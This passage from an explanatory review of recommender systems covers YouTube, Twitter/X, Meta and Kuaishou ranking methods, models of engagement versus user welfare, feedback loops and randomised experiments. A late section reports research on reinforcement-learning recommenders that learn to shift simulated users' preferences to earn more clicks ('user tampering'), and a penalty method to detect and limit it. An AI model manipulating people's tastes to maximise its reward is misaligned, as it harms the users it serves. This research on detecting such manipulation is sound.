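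*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* tests the approximation on simulated data. When one showing in a thousand led to a click, the model's estimate matched the true average to four decimal places, at 0.0582. When half of the showings led to clicks, the estimate was 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3. The formula predicts this doubling, since 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

The error can change the ranking because it is larger for videos with high click rates. Suppose 30% of people click on one video and watch for 2 minutes, while 5% click on another and watch for 13. The second video produces more watch time per showing, 0.65 minutes compared with 0.60. But the model estimates 0.86 for the first and 0.68 for the second, so it ranks the first higher. The method was adopted to reduce the influence of clickbait, but it still has a slight bias toward clicks, which matters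 little when click rates are low. Adding a copy of each clicked showing to the training data, labeled as unclicked, would remove the bias because the denominator would then be *N*.

Covington and Adams report that the share of watch time their model mispredicted rose 4.1% when it gave clicked and unclicked showings equal weight. This is unsurprising, since their offline measure was weighted by watch time. The final ranking score was usually a simple function of expected watch time, and the engineers kept adjusting that function in live tests.

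### Rewarding what happens after the click

The 2016 model counts the minutes a person spends on the recommended video, whereas YouTube had told creators in 2012 that it cared about the whole session. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a candidate generator that takes later viewing into account. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, learns from rewards rather than correct answers. It makes recommendations more likely if good results followed them. The reward for a video included what the user did over the next 4 to 10 hours, with later behaviour counting for less. Videos that people did not click received no reward.

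REINFORCE normally learns from its own choices, but letting an untrained system pick videos for millions of people would be a bad idea. So Chen and colleagues used logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, which creates a feedback loop unless something corrects for it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains their demonstration, in which ten items are numbered 1 to 10 and each earns a reward equal to its number. The old system favours the worst items, showing item 1 ten times in every 55 and item 10 only once.

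| Item | Reward | Showings in 55 | Total reward in the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Without a correction, the new system ends up recommending items in proportion to the last column. It prefers the middling items and treats the best one like the worst. As with Spotify's random recommendations, the correction gives more weight to items that the old system rarely showed. It multiplies each logged reward by this ratio:

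chance that the new system picks the item / chance that the old system picked it

The system then learns to pick item 10. Spotify knew how likely its old system had been to pick each item, but YouTube's logs came from a mixture of systems, so Chen and colleagues trained another model to estimate those probabilities.

Another correction accounts for YouTube showing several videos at once. If one item has a reward of 10, another has 9 and the rest have 1, ordinary REINFORCE learns to pick the first item almost every time. This works for a single slot but wastes the second slot on a page with two. With *K* slots and a probability π of picking an item, the correction multiplies the item's learning signal by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. For two slots, this multiplier is 1.8 when π is 0.1 but only 0.2 when π is 0.9, so once an item will probably be on the page anyway, training does little to raise its probability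 further. In the simulation, the corrected system picked the two high-reward items about 60% and 40% of the time.

Live experiments on YouTube supported both corrections. The corrections changed how accurately the system optimized its reward, but the reward stayed the same within each comparison.

### Several objectives and a correction for position

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranker with several objectives. Engagement objectives include clicks and time watched. Satisfaction objectives include whether the user will like the video or rate it highly. The two kinds can conflict, since people may watch a video to the end and then regret it.

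Objectives can interfere with each other when one network is trained for all of them, but training a separate network for each takes too much computation. In YouTube's ranker, all the objectives share a group of small networks called experts. As KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) explains, each objective has its own gate, which sets how much weight each expert gets. For example, predicting likes might rely mainly on two experts, and predicting watch time on three others. In live tests, a version with eight experts raised YouTube's engagement measure by 0.45% and its satisfaction measure by 3.07%, compared with a network that shared everything.

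The ranker multiplies its predictions into a single score, using weights that engineers set by hand. Suppose the weights are exponents, and one video has 6 expected minutes of watch time and a 2% chance of a like, while another has 5 minutes and 4%. If minutes and likes both have a weight of 1, the second video scores higher, 0.20 to 0.12. If the weight on likes falls to 0.2, the first scores higher, 2.7 to 2.6. The predictions are the same in both cases, so neither more data nor a better model can determine which weight is right.

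The ranker also corrects for position. People click more on the top suggestion partly because it is at the top, and a model that ignores this learns that whatever the old system put first was good. YouTube added a small network, the "shallow tower", whose only inputs are the position and a few other details, such as device type. During training, the system adds this network's output to the main network's. When ranking new videos, the system leaves the position out.

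Suppose 20% of people click on a video in the first slot and 10% click on another in the sixth. Logistic regression uses the logarithm of the odds, which is −1.39 for the first video and −2.20 for the second. If the shallow tower learns that the first slot adds 1.0 compared with the sixth, the first video's score without that advantage is −2.39, equal to a click rate of 8.4% in the sixth slot. The second video gets 10% there, so it is the better choice. The shallow tower improved YouTube's engagement measure by 0.24%, whereas giving the main network the position as another input did not help.

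### Quality watch time and surveys

By 2019 YouTube was looking for a company-wide measure broader than watch time. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, reported that the company had introduced two internal metrics in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than hold people's attention, but the company had not decided how to calculate it. Bergen and Shaw relied on unnamed sources, and YouTube declined to comment on the new metrics.

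A spokeswoman said that YouTube had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, objected that these measures reflect the opinions of a channel's own fans. Red Ice TV, which critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its five most recent videos at the time. The measures can also understate satisfaction, as when many viewers clicked "dislike" on YouTube's review of 2018 to protest against the company's policies for creators.

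In 2021 YouTube described a more definite measure, "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the watch time as valued only if the rating is four or five. Most people never see or answer a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict their ratings and tests it on survey responses left out of the training data.

Suppose each viewer watches one video for 10 minutes and another for 7, and 50% would give the first four or five stars while 90% would give the second that rating. Counting only minutes watched by people who would give those ratings, the first video has 5 valued minutes per viewer and the second has 6.3, so the second ranks higher despite its shorter watch time. YouTube has not published how much weight the survey predictions have in its ranking. The survey can identify viewing that people regret, but it doesn't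 address Lewis's objection, because viewers may be satisfied with something harmful.

### Twitter's published weights

Twitter released much of the code behind its For You feed on March 31, 2023, and published the weights in its ranking formula a few days later. The system first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then predicted the probability of ten kinds of reaction to each post, and the ranking score was a weighted sum:

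score = Σ weight × predicted probability

The table works through an invented post without a video. The weights are the ones Twitter published, but the probabilities are made up.

| Reaction | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 |
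| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 | 0.3% | 0.036 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 | 1% | 0.110 |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 | 2% | 0.200 |
| Watch at least half of the video | 0.005 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Block or mute the author, or ask for fewer such posts | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 |
| Report the post | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 |
| **Total** | | | **0.555** |

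Twitter's documentation explains that it originally chose the weights so that each reaction would contribute about equally to the average score. Replies are rarer than likes, so a weight 27 times as large doesn't mean that Twitter considered a reply 27 times as valuable. Twitter had since adjusted the weights from time to time to improve "platform metrics". The launch metrics therefore determined the weights in the ranking score, and Twitter did not publish those metrics.

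The formula gives friendly and hostile replies the same weight. Suppose a more provocative version of the same post tripled the chance of a reply to 3% and the chance of a block, mute or similar complaint to 0.3%. The extra replies would add 0.27 to the score and the extra complaints would subtract 0.148, raising the score to 0.677. Each complaint carries a large penalty, but most people who dislike a post do not complain.

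After computing the weighted sum, Twitter's code reduced the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that one person would not fill the feed. It also had a setting that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Outsiders could not reproduce anyone's feed, because Twitter released neither the trained ranking model nor the data used to train it. Facebook also used a weighted formula, known mainly from leaked documents.

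### X's release of 2026

The company, by then called X, published a new version of its code in January 2026. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, had replaced the old ranking network. It was adapted from Grok, the language model made by Musk's AI company xAI. The 2023 system relied on thousands of inputs that engineers designed, such as counts of past interactions between two users. X said it had removed every such input and that the transformer learned what was relevant from the user's sequence of likes, replies and other actions.

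The ranking score is still a weighted sum of predicted reactions. These now also include sharing a post, following its author, expanding a photo and dwelling on a post without clicking anything. Blocks, mutes, reports and "not interested" still lower the score. X left the values of the weights out of the January 2026 release, so readers can't check whether tripling replies could still outweigh tripling complaints, as it could under the 2023 weights.

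X's transformer also scores each post independently of the other candidates. A later step reduces how often the same author appears.

### Generative recommenders

Generative recommenders built for video and feeds predict what comes next in a user's history, much as a language model continues a text, whereas Spotify's worked from a written request. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's version, HSTU (hierarchical sequential transduction unit), which puts items and reactions into one sequence, such as video 1, liked, video 2, skipped. The system ranks a new video by adding it to the end of the sequence and predicting the user's reaction. It finds candidates by predicting the next item the user will react to positively.

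Standard transformers had to be modified for this purpose because their attention operation loses information about how strong an interest is. Attention takes a weighted average of the earlier entries in a sequence, with weights that add up to 1. If somebody has watched only cooking videos, all very similar, the average is almost the same whether they watched two or twenty. HSTU drops the requirement that the weights add up to 1, so twenty videos can have a larger effect than two.

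Zhai and colleagues report that their largest models had 1.5 trillion parameters and quality kept improving as they trained with more computation. In a live test, the ranking model raised Meta's main engagement measure by 12.4% and its main consumption measure by 4.4%. These are large gains for a mature service, but both measures track how much people use it.

HSTU still finds and ranks candidates in separate steps. OneRec, built by the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, generates the list directly. It gives each video a short code, and similar videos have codes that begin the same way (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *OneRec*). A code with three parts and 1,000 possible values for each could distinguish a billion videos, while the model would choose among only 1,000 options at a time. The model takes the codes of videos the user has watched and generates codes for a whole session of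 recommendations. Because no earlier model selects a short list, a good video can no longer be lost at that stage.

OneRec first learns to imitate good sessions. Kuaishou defined these by engagement, using criteria such as watching at least five videos, watching for long enough in total, and liking or sharing something. The model then generates several possible sessions for the same user, and a separate reward model scores them on predicted watch time, likes and follows. The best and worst sessions form a pair for further training:

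loss = −ln σ(β × (change for the best − change for the worst))

The "change" is how much the logarithm of a session's probability has risen since this stage of training began. β sets how strongly the model responds, and σ is the same function as in BPR. The loss also has the same form as BPR's, but the preference comes from the reward model's predictions instead of the user's recorded behavior. If the reward model overestimates how long people will watch a certain kind of video, OneRec will learn to recommend too much of it.

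In Kuaishou's live test, OneRec increased watch time by 1.6%. According to a June 2025 technical report, it was handling about a quarter of requests at roughly a tenth of the old system's running cost. It increased time spent in the main app by 0.54% and in a lighter version by 1.24%. The saving may have mattered to Kuaishou as much as the extra viewing.

YouTube has tried combining old and new methods. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) adapted a pretrained language model to generate video codes and used it to supply candidates alongside the existing system. X's ranker is also a hybrid, using a transformer to predict reactions and a weighted sum to turn those predictions into a score.

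*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on YouTube's reinforcement-learning system to optimise the total reward over a session. The YouTube system, by Chen and colleagues, corrected only for the current recommendation, using the ratio of the new system's probability of making it to the old system's. The 2026 method multiplies these ratios over several steps, because a different first recommendation may lead to a different second one. This accounts better for what would happen under the new system, but the products can become extreme. If the new system is three times as likely as the old one to make each of four recommendations, a logged session containing them gets a weight of 81, and a few unusual sessions can dominate what the model learns.

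## Theory and simulation: when maximising engagement fails the user

YouTube, Netflix and Spotify all came to judge recommendations mainly by what people did with them, and there is a good argument for doing so. Time spent on a video site can't be spent on something else, so a person who keeps choosing the site apparently prefers it to the alternatives. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. People express their tastes this way many times a day without filling in a form. A company that overrules their behaviour has to substitute somebody else's judgement.

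The argument requires four conditions. The choice must reflect the person's considered judgement rather than a passing impulse. The person must know roughly what they are choosing, unlike the YouTube user who clicked on four videos before finding the boxing match. A minute spent on one item must be worth about as much as a minute on another. And the recommendations must not change the tastes that the choices are supposed to reveal.

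### A user in two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop the first condition by modelling a platform that aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have wanted someone to take the bowl away.

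In the model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform. While it is interested, it gets an average value *v* from each item and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item it stays interested with probability *q*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the span of the content. The impulsive self makes no plans. Each item appeals to it with probability *p*, which they call moreishness, and when one does, the user goes straight on to the next.

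Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost *W* each. The user leaves only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. On average, a session contains 1 / (1 − q) items that the user wanted and p / (1 − p) that they did not:

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. In the table, *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and the content becomes steadily more moreish.

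| Moreishness (*p*) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

If a platform tried these versions in order, session length would double, and then the user would leave altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the version with the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit.

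Better content can produce the same session length. If *p* is 0 and *q* rises to 0.9, the platform would again record ten items consumed, but the user wants all of them and has a welfare of 10.

Moreish content is often good. Suppose an item's value also rises with its moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. Moving *p* from 0 to 0.5 then raises both session length and welfare from 5 to 6. At 0.8, sessions reach 9 items while welfare drops to 4.2. The longest sessions, about 13.6 items, come at a *p* of roughly 0.9, where welfare is again zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only at lower values of *p*.

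Engagement and welfare can also diverge without an impulsive self, if the third condition fails. For example, a short repair video might have *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.5, and a drawn-out series on the same repair *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.8. The short version gives two items and a welfare of 4, while the series gives five items and a welfare of 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

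### What a platform could learn from who stays away

A company can detect some of this without asking users how they feel. Suppose the table also included a second user with better alternatives, for whom *W* = 1.25. When *p* is 0.5, both users visit and consume six items each. When *p* is 0.8, the second user stays away and the first consumes nine. The average session grows from 6 items to 9, but total consumption falls from 12 to 9. The change would therefore pass an A/B test based on minutes per visit but fail one based on total use by everyone in the group, including people who never came back. This gives some support to Netflix's preference for retention over viewing time.

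The model also helps predict the effects of design changes. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and reminders with a moreishness and value of 0 and a span close to 1 replace a random tenth of the items. The average session shrinks from 9 items to 8.1, and the user's welfare rises from 1 to 1.9. If the content were not moreish at all, the same reminders would lower welfare from 5 to 4.4, because they would only interrupt people who wanted to continue. Autoplay works in the opposite direction, since it gives the reflective self fewer chances to stop.

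These results depend on counting only what the reflective self values. Someone who meant to watch five videos and watched ten may have enjoyed the last five, and it is not obvious that the plan should matter more than the enjoyment. The model also makes platforms look better by assuming that users foresee how long they will get stuck and stay away when the visit would not be worth it. Someone without that foresight would still visit at *p* = 0.9, consume 14 items and end up with a welfare of −4.

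The paper does not estimate *p*, *q* or *v* for any real service, so it does not show whether YouTube's content resembles the chips or, in another of its comparisons, salad. Kleinberg and colleagues thank Cristos Goodrow, who proposed YouTube's watch-time goal, for his feedback. In a later experiment on Twitter, researchers compared what people engaged with and what they said they wanted.

### Training on the system's own output

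A recommender can also mislead itself about users who have only one mind and never change it. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated small communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared at each step, and every user consumed exactly one item per step, never the same one twice. Users had a good but imperfect idea of how much they would like each item. They chose the one with the highest value of:

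apparent value × rank^(−0.8)

where rank is the item's position in the recommended list. The item in tenth place therefore had to look 6.3 times as good as the item in first place for the user to pick it.

Chaney and colleagues tested four kinds of recommender, based on popularity, content tags, friends' choices and matrix factorisation. They compared these with random recommendations and with an ideal system based on every user's true tastes. They measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one of them had consumed. Two users with ten items each and four in common would score 4 / 16, or 0.25.

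Some similarity between users is desirable, because people with similar tastes should end up with some of the same things. When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the difference then faded. When the recommenders retrained at every step on the choices they had influenced, all four made users more alike than the ideal system did. This extra similarity kept growing, but users did not like what they got correspondingly more. The users who lost most compared with ideal recommendations were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's.

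The strong effect of rank causes this, because the recommenders treat a choice made partly for its position as pure evidence of taste and put the item back at the top. A system that corrects for position, as YouTube's did by 2019, or gives more weight to rarely shown items should suffer less. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting could make users both less alike and better off. Their main result therefore applies more to systems retrained without such corrections than to services that already make them. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool, includes its own version of the experiment and lets users vary the assumptions.

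### Interests that run away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, drop the fourth condition and let tastes move. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the chance of a click is 1 / (1 + e^(−μ)). If the user clicks, μ rises by a small amount δ. If the user sees the item and does not click, μ falls by δ. Each showing therefore changes it on average by:

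δ × (2 × chance of a click − 1)

With δ = 0.01, the chance of a click at μ = 1 is 73%, so interest grows by about 0.0046 per showing on average. At μ = −1 the chance is 27%, and interest falls by the same amount. Mild likes and dislikes therefore tend to become strong ones.

Jiang and colleagues call this degeneracy. They prove that a user's interest in an item will almost certainly diverge to plus or minus infinity if it moves in limited steps and, beyond some level, always drifts outward at more than a fixed minimum rate. The proof covers a single item shown endlessly, with no recommender choosing it. Under these assumptions, a recommender affects only how often the user sees each item, and therefore how fast their interest in it changes.

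They then simulated a service that showed the user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. For roughly half of the items, δ was negative, so clicking reduced the user's interest. Every system except random selection soon narrowed its recommendations to the five items that clicks reinforced most strongly. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests drove those interests to extremes faster than bandits that had to learn from clicks, and random selection was slowest. More accurate prediction was worse for the user's range of interests because the system kept showing the items most likely to get another click.

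Adding small random errors to the perfect predictor made it even more damaging. It would otherwise have kept showing the items the user liked at the start, but the errors led it to others that were more strongly self-reinforcing. Only larger errors slowed the process. The remedies that worked were to keep exploring and to keep adding items to the catalogue, so that no item was shown too often. Thompson sampling, the method Spotify's researchers used for new podcasts, prevented runaway interests only when new items arrived at a steady rate.

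All this follows from the rule that a click feeds interest. People also get tired of things, and in an appendix Jiang and colleagues consider a rule that can represent this:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

With *k* = −0.5 and *b* = 1, interest settles at 2 wherever it starts. With any positive *k*, it usually diverges. The simulations used invented users, so they do not show which rule describes real ones. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that a service cannot observe interest directly and would need a good proxy to look for this effect.

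### More variety for each person, less overall

By the mid-2000s, some people thought recommenders led users from hits to obscure works, while others thought they made hits bigger. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) showed how both views could seem true.

Fleder and Hosanagar began with a shop that sells two products, white and black. Without recommendations, a customer picks white with probability *p*. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer accepts with probability *r*. A 2008 draft of their paper uses the example of *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5. If white gets ahead and stays there, half the customers accept the recommendation and 70% of the others choose white anyway, so its share settles at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85%. If black gets ahead and stays there, white's share settles at 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. White ends up ahead in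 about 73% of runs. In the rest, a few early sales give black 65% of the market, although only 30% of customers would have chosen it without a recommendation.

This shop is too simple to be a good model of a real catalogue, so Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated 50 customers and 50 products placed on a map of tastes. Customers preferred products close to them on the map, but at first knew mainly the mainstream ones. A recommendation made a customer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. Fleder and Hosanagar measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all sales. Without recommendations, the coefficient was 0.72.

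| Recommender | Change in Gini coefficient | Change in distinct products bought per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most popular product among similar customers | +0.09 | −0.20 |
| The same, with a discount for overall popularity | +0.02 | +0.15 |

With the second recommender, the average customer bought a wider range of products while sales as a whole became more concentrated. A small invented example shows how both can happen. Four people each play a different album, and a fifth album has no listeners. A recommender then leads all four to spend half their listening time on the fifth album. Each person now plays two albums instead of one, but because they all added the same album, the most-played album's share of listening has risen from 25% to 50%, and the Gini coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3.

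The outcome depends heavily on how persuasive recommendations are. When they only made customers aware of a product, the first recommender slightly raised concentration and the second slightly reduced it. Weak recommendations helped the shop sell more and customers find products closer to their tastes. Strong ones also raised sales but led customers to products that suited them less well. Fleder and Hosanagar add that this result could overstate the loss to customers, since recommendations also save them the trouble of searching.

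A recommender's effect on sales diversity also depends on what it replaces. In the simulation, a list of the five bestsellers raised the Gini coefficient to about 0.85, so a shop that replaced such a list with either recommender would have made its sales more diverse.

In the 2026 simulation of Netflix by Zielnicki and colleagues, the company's current recommender concentrated viewing less than basic matrix factorisation did, which fits an effect that varies with the recommender's design. Fleder and Hosanagar's result therefore holds for recommenders that rely on past sales, and should not be generalised to all recommenders.

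### Creators who respond to the ranking

Fleder and Hosanagar kept the set of products fixed. On a site where anyone can upload, the ranking also affects what people make, and Chaney and colleagues raise the possibility that this changes the collection users choose from. A simple game shows how this can happen. Two creators compete for 10,000 showings, and the site gives them all to the video with the higher click rate, or splits them equally if there is a tie. An honest title gets clicks from 5% of viewers and a misleading one from 8%. Misleading people takes some effort and hurts a creator's reputation, which together are as bad for the creator as losing 200 clicks. The table gives one creator's net gain in clicks.

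| Own title | Rival is honest | Rival misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 250 | 0 |
| Misleading | 600 | 200 |

A misleading title is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both creators use one. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither creator can gain by changing only their own choice. Each creator nets 200, compared with 250 if both had used honest titles. The site's total clicks rise from 500 to 800. If viewers stay for six minutes after an honest title and two after a misleading one, total viewing falls from 3,000 minutes to 1,600.

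Competition for rank produces this result. If the site split its showings equally regardless of title, an honest creator would get 250 clicks and a misleading one a net 200, so neither would mislead. With competition, misleading is always the better choice when the resulting loss to the creator is less than half the total clicks that two misleading titles would get (half is 400 here). If that loss is also above 150, both creators end up worse off than if both had been honest.

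Ranking by watch time reverses the outcome, because an honest title yields 0.30 minutes of viewing per showing and a misleading one yields 0.16. Neither creator then has a reason to mislead, though either might try padding their videos, as some creators did after YouTube switched to watch time in 2012. The game doesn't account for viewers remembering who misled them. If they learned to avoid those creators, the 8% click rate would fall, and honest titles could do better even under a ranking by clicks.

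### Users who become easier to satisfy

A recommender's prediction score can improve because the system learns more about its users or because its users become more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes the second possibility as auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the data a system encounters, such as the mix of users or their tastes, caused by the system's own behaviour. The incentive to cause this shift is "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Changing the learning algorithm or the training procedure can lead the system to start acting on a hidden incentive, even if the stated objective stays the same.

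The period over which a system maximises clicks makes a large difference to what it recommends. In a hypothetical example, a service shows a user one video a day. A calm video always has a 50% chance of a click. A provocative one starts at 40%, but each showing increases the user's taste for such videos and raises the chance by ten percentage points, up to 80%. The table shows the total expected clicks.

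| Days counted | Calm videos only | Provocative videos only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

A myopic system, which counts only the next click, shows the calm video. A system that plans four or more days ahead gets more clicks in total by accepting fewer at first and changing the user's taste. No one has to program it to change the user's taste, because doing so produces the most clicks.

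*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) demonstrates this kind of behaviour in a simulation of media recommendation. The system used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that estimates the total future reward from each available action. It learned to make recommendations that shifted the simulated users' preferences, which the paper calls user tampering. The paper concludes from a causal analysis that remedies for similar problems elsewhere in reinforcement learning would not work here. The experiment depends on simulated users whose tastes respond to recommendations, so it shows that an ordinary algorithm can find such a strategy where one exists, but not how far real people's tastes would move.

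Published accounts of deployed systems give reasons to doubt that they plan in this way. YouTube's 2018 reinforcement-learning recommender counted rewards only hours ahead, too short a period to capture the benefit of a change in taste that takes days, and the 2026 method that builds on it optimises a single session. Spotify's podcast score covers a much longer period, but it counts only returns to one show and does not plan a series of recommendations. A system that planned to change people over several months would also face the difficulty that kept Netflix from training directly on retention.

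A service could still change its users without planning to. In the example, two chance showings of provocative videos raise the click rate on such videos to 60%, and from then on even a myopic system recommends them over the alternatives. A/B tests can also have the same effect as planning. If a company tests many versions for several months each and keeps those that people use most, it will favour a version that happens to have changed people's habits, even though no model in the system optimises for anything beyond the next click. Neither process requires advanced AI or would be visible in a description of the training loss.

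*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to check for such changes before releasing a recommender. The method learns from data how users' preferences develop, predicts how a new recommender would change them, and compares the result with "safe shifts" that the designers consider acceptable. It can then penalise a recommender during training for moving preferences too far from these shifts. In simulations, both myopic and reinforcement-learning recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts when trained with the penalty.

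The test used simulated users, and applying it to real ones would require a model of how preferences lead to choices. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, a company could check only whether the model predicts behaviour well. It would also have to decide which shifts in preference count as safe. After months of recommendations, one user might come to love jazz and another to need a daily argument about politics. Both would have changed, and both might be using the service more.

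## Randomised experiments: what changes when the ranking changes

Randomised experiments use real users instead of simulated ones. Researchers randomly assign users to groups that see different rankings. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the ranking.

Several of these experiments measure effects in standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely people's answers vary. An increase of 0.1 SD would move somebody from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Small samples produce wide intervals, and if an interval includes zero, the experiment has not clearly shown an effect in either direction.

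### Eight charts from the same 48 songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Its 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, chose songs to play, rated them from one to five stars and could then download them. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

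The site randomly divided the people who saw download counts among eight "worlds". Each world kept its own counts, starting from zero, so the same songs had eight separate chances to become hits. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, arranged randomly for each person. The second time, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded songs came first.

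The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, as Fleder and Hosanagar later did. They measured unpredictability by averaging the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. If a song got 2%, 5% and 11% of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, and the average would be 6.

In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without download counts. It was also less predictable, and both effects were stronger with the sorted column. Differences this large between the conditions would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the group without counts as a measure of its quality. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

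This supports the finding from Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated shop that a few early sales could decide which product dominated. But the sorted column both made the counts more noticeable and moved the popular songs to the top, so the experiment can't separate people who followed the crowd from people who started at the top of the page. Everyone in a world also saw the same chart, so Music Lab did not test personalised recommendations.

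Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and many more songs. In their experiment, people could take part only once and could not discuss the songs with each other.

### Podcasts for people who had never played one

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries, run from April 18 to May 2, 2019. The users had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service, and all were eligible to see a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home page. The control group got the most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. The treatment group got podcasts that a neural network predicted each person would follow, based on demographics and the music they played.

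Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.90%, give or take 3.81 percentage points. The absolute increase was small, because the control group averaged only 0.077 streams per person over the two weeks. The increase came from a 36.33% rise in the number of people who streamed any podcast, while the average number of streams per listener fell slightly.

Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening with Shannon entropy:

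entropy = −Σ s × ln s

Here *s* is the share of a person's streams in each of Spotify's 13 podcast categories. Someone who listens to only one category scores 0, and someone who splits their listening equally between two scores 0.69. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the average score was 11.51% lower with personalised recommendations, give or take 1.08 points.

People often remember that figure, but Holtz and colleagues say it is not a causal estimate, because the treatment also changed who listened to podcasts. Suppose 10 of 100 users listen to podcasts, and each of the ten divides their time equally between two categories. Better recommendations then lead four more users to try one podcast each. The average entropy among listeners falls from 0.69 to 0.50, although the original ten have not changed what they listen to. In the actual experiment, average entropy across all users,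 with non-listeners counted as zero, rose by 21.16%.

The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened to a podcast with either set of recommendations. These listeners' entropy fell by 0.070 (0.062 to 0.076). This is better evidence that personalisation narrowed individual listening, but it assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between these people and those who started listening only because of personalisation.

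Each person heard a narrower range, but listening varied more between people. A measure of how far each listener's mix of categories differed from the average mix rose by 5.96% (5.45% to 6.44%). Streams were also spread more evenly across the 1,000 most popular podcasts, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.692 to 0.642.

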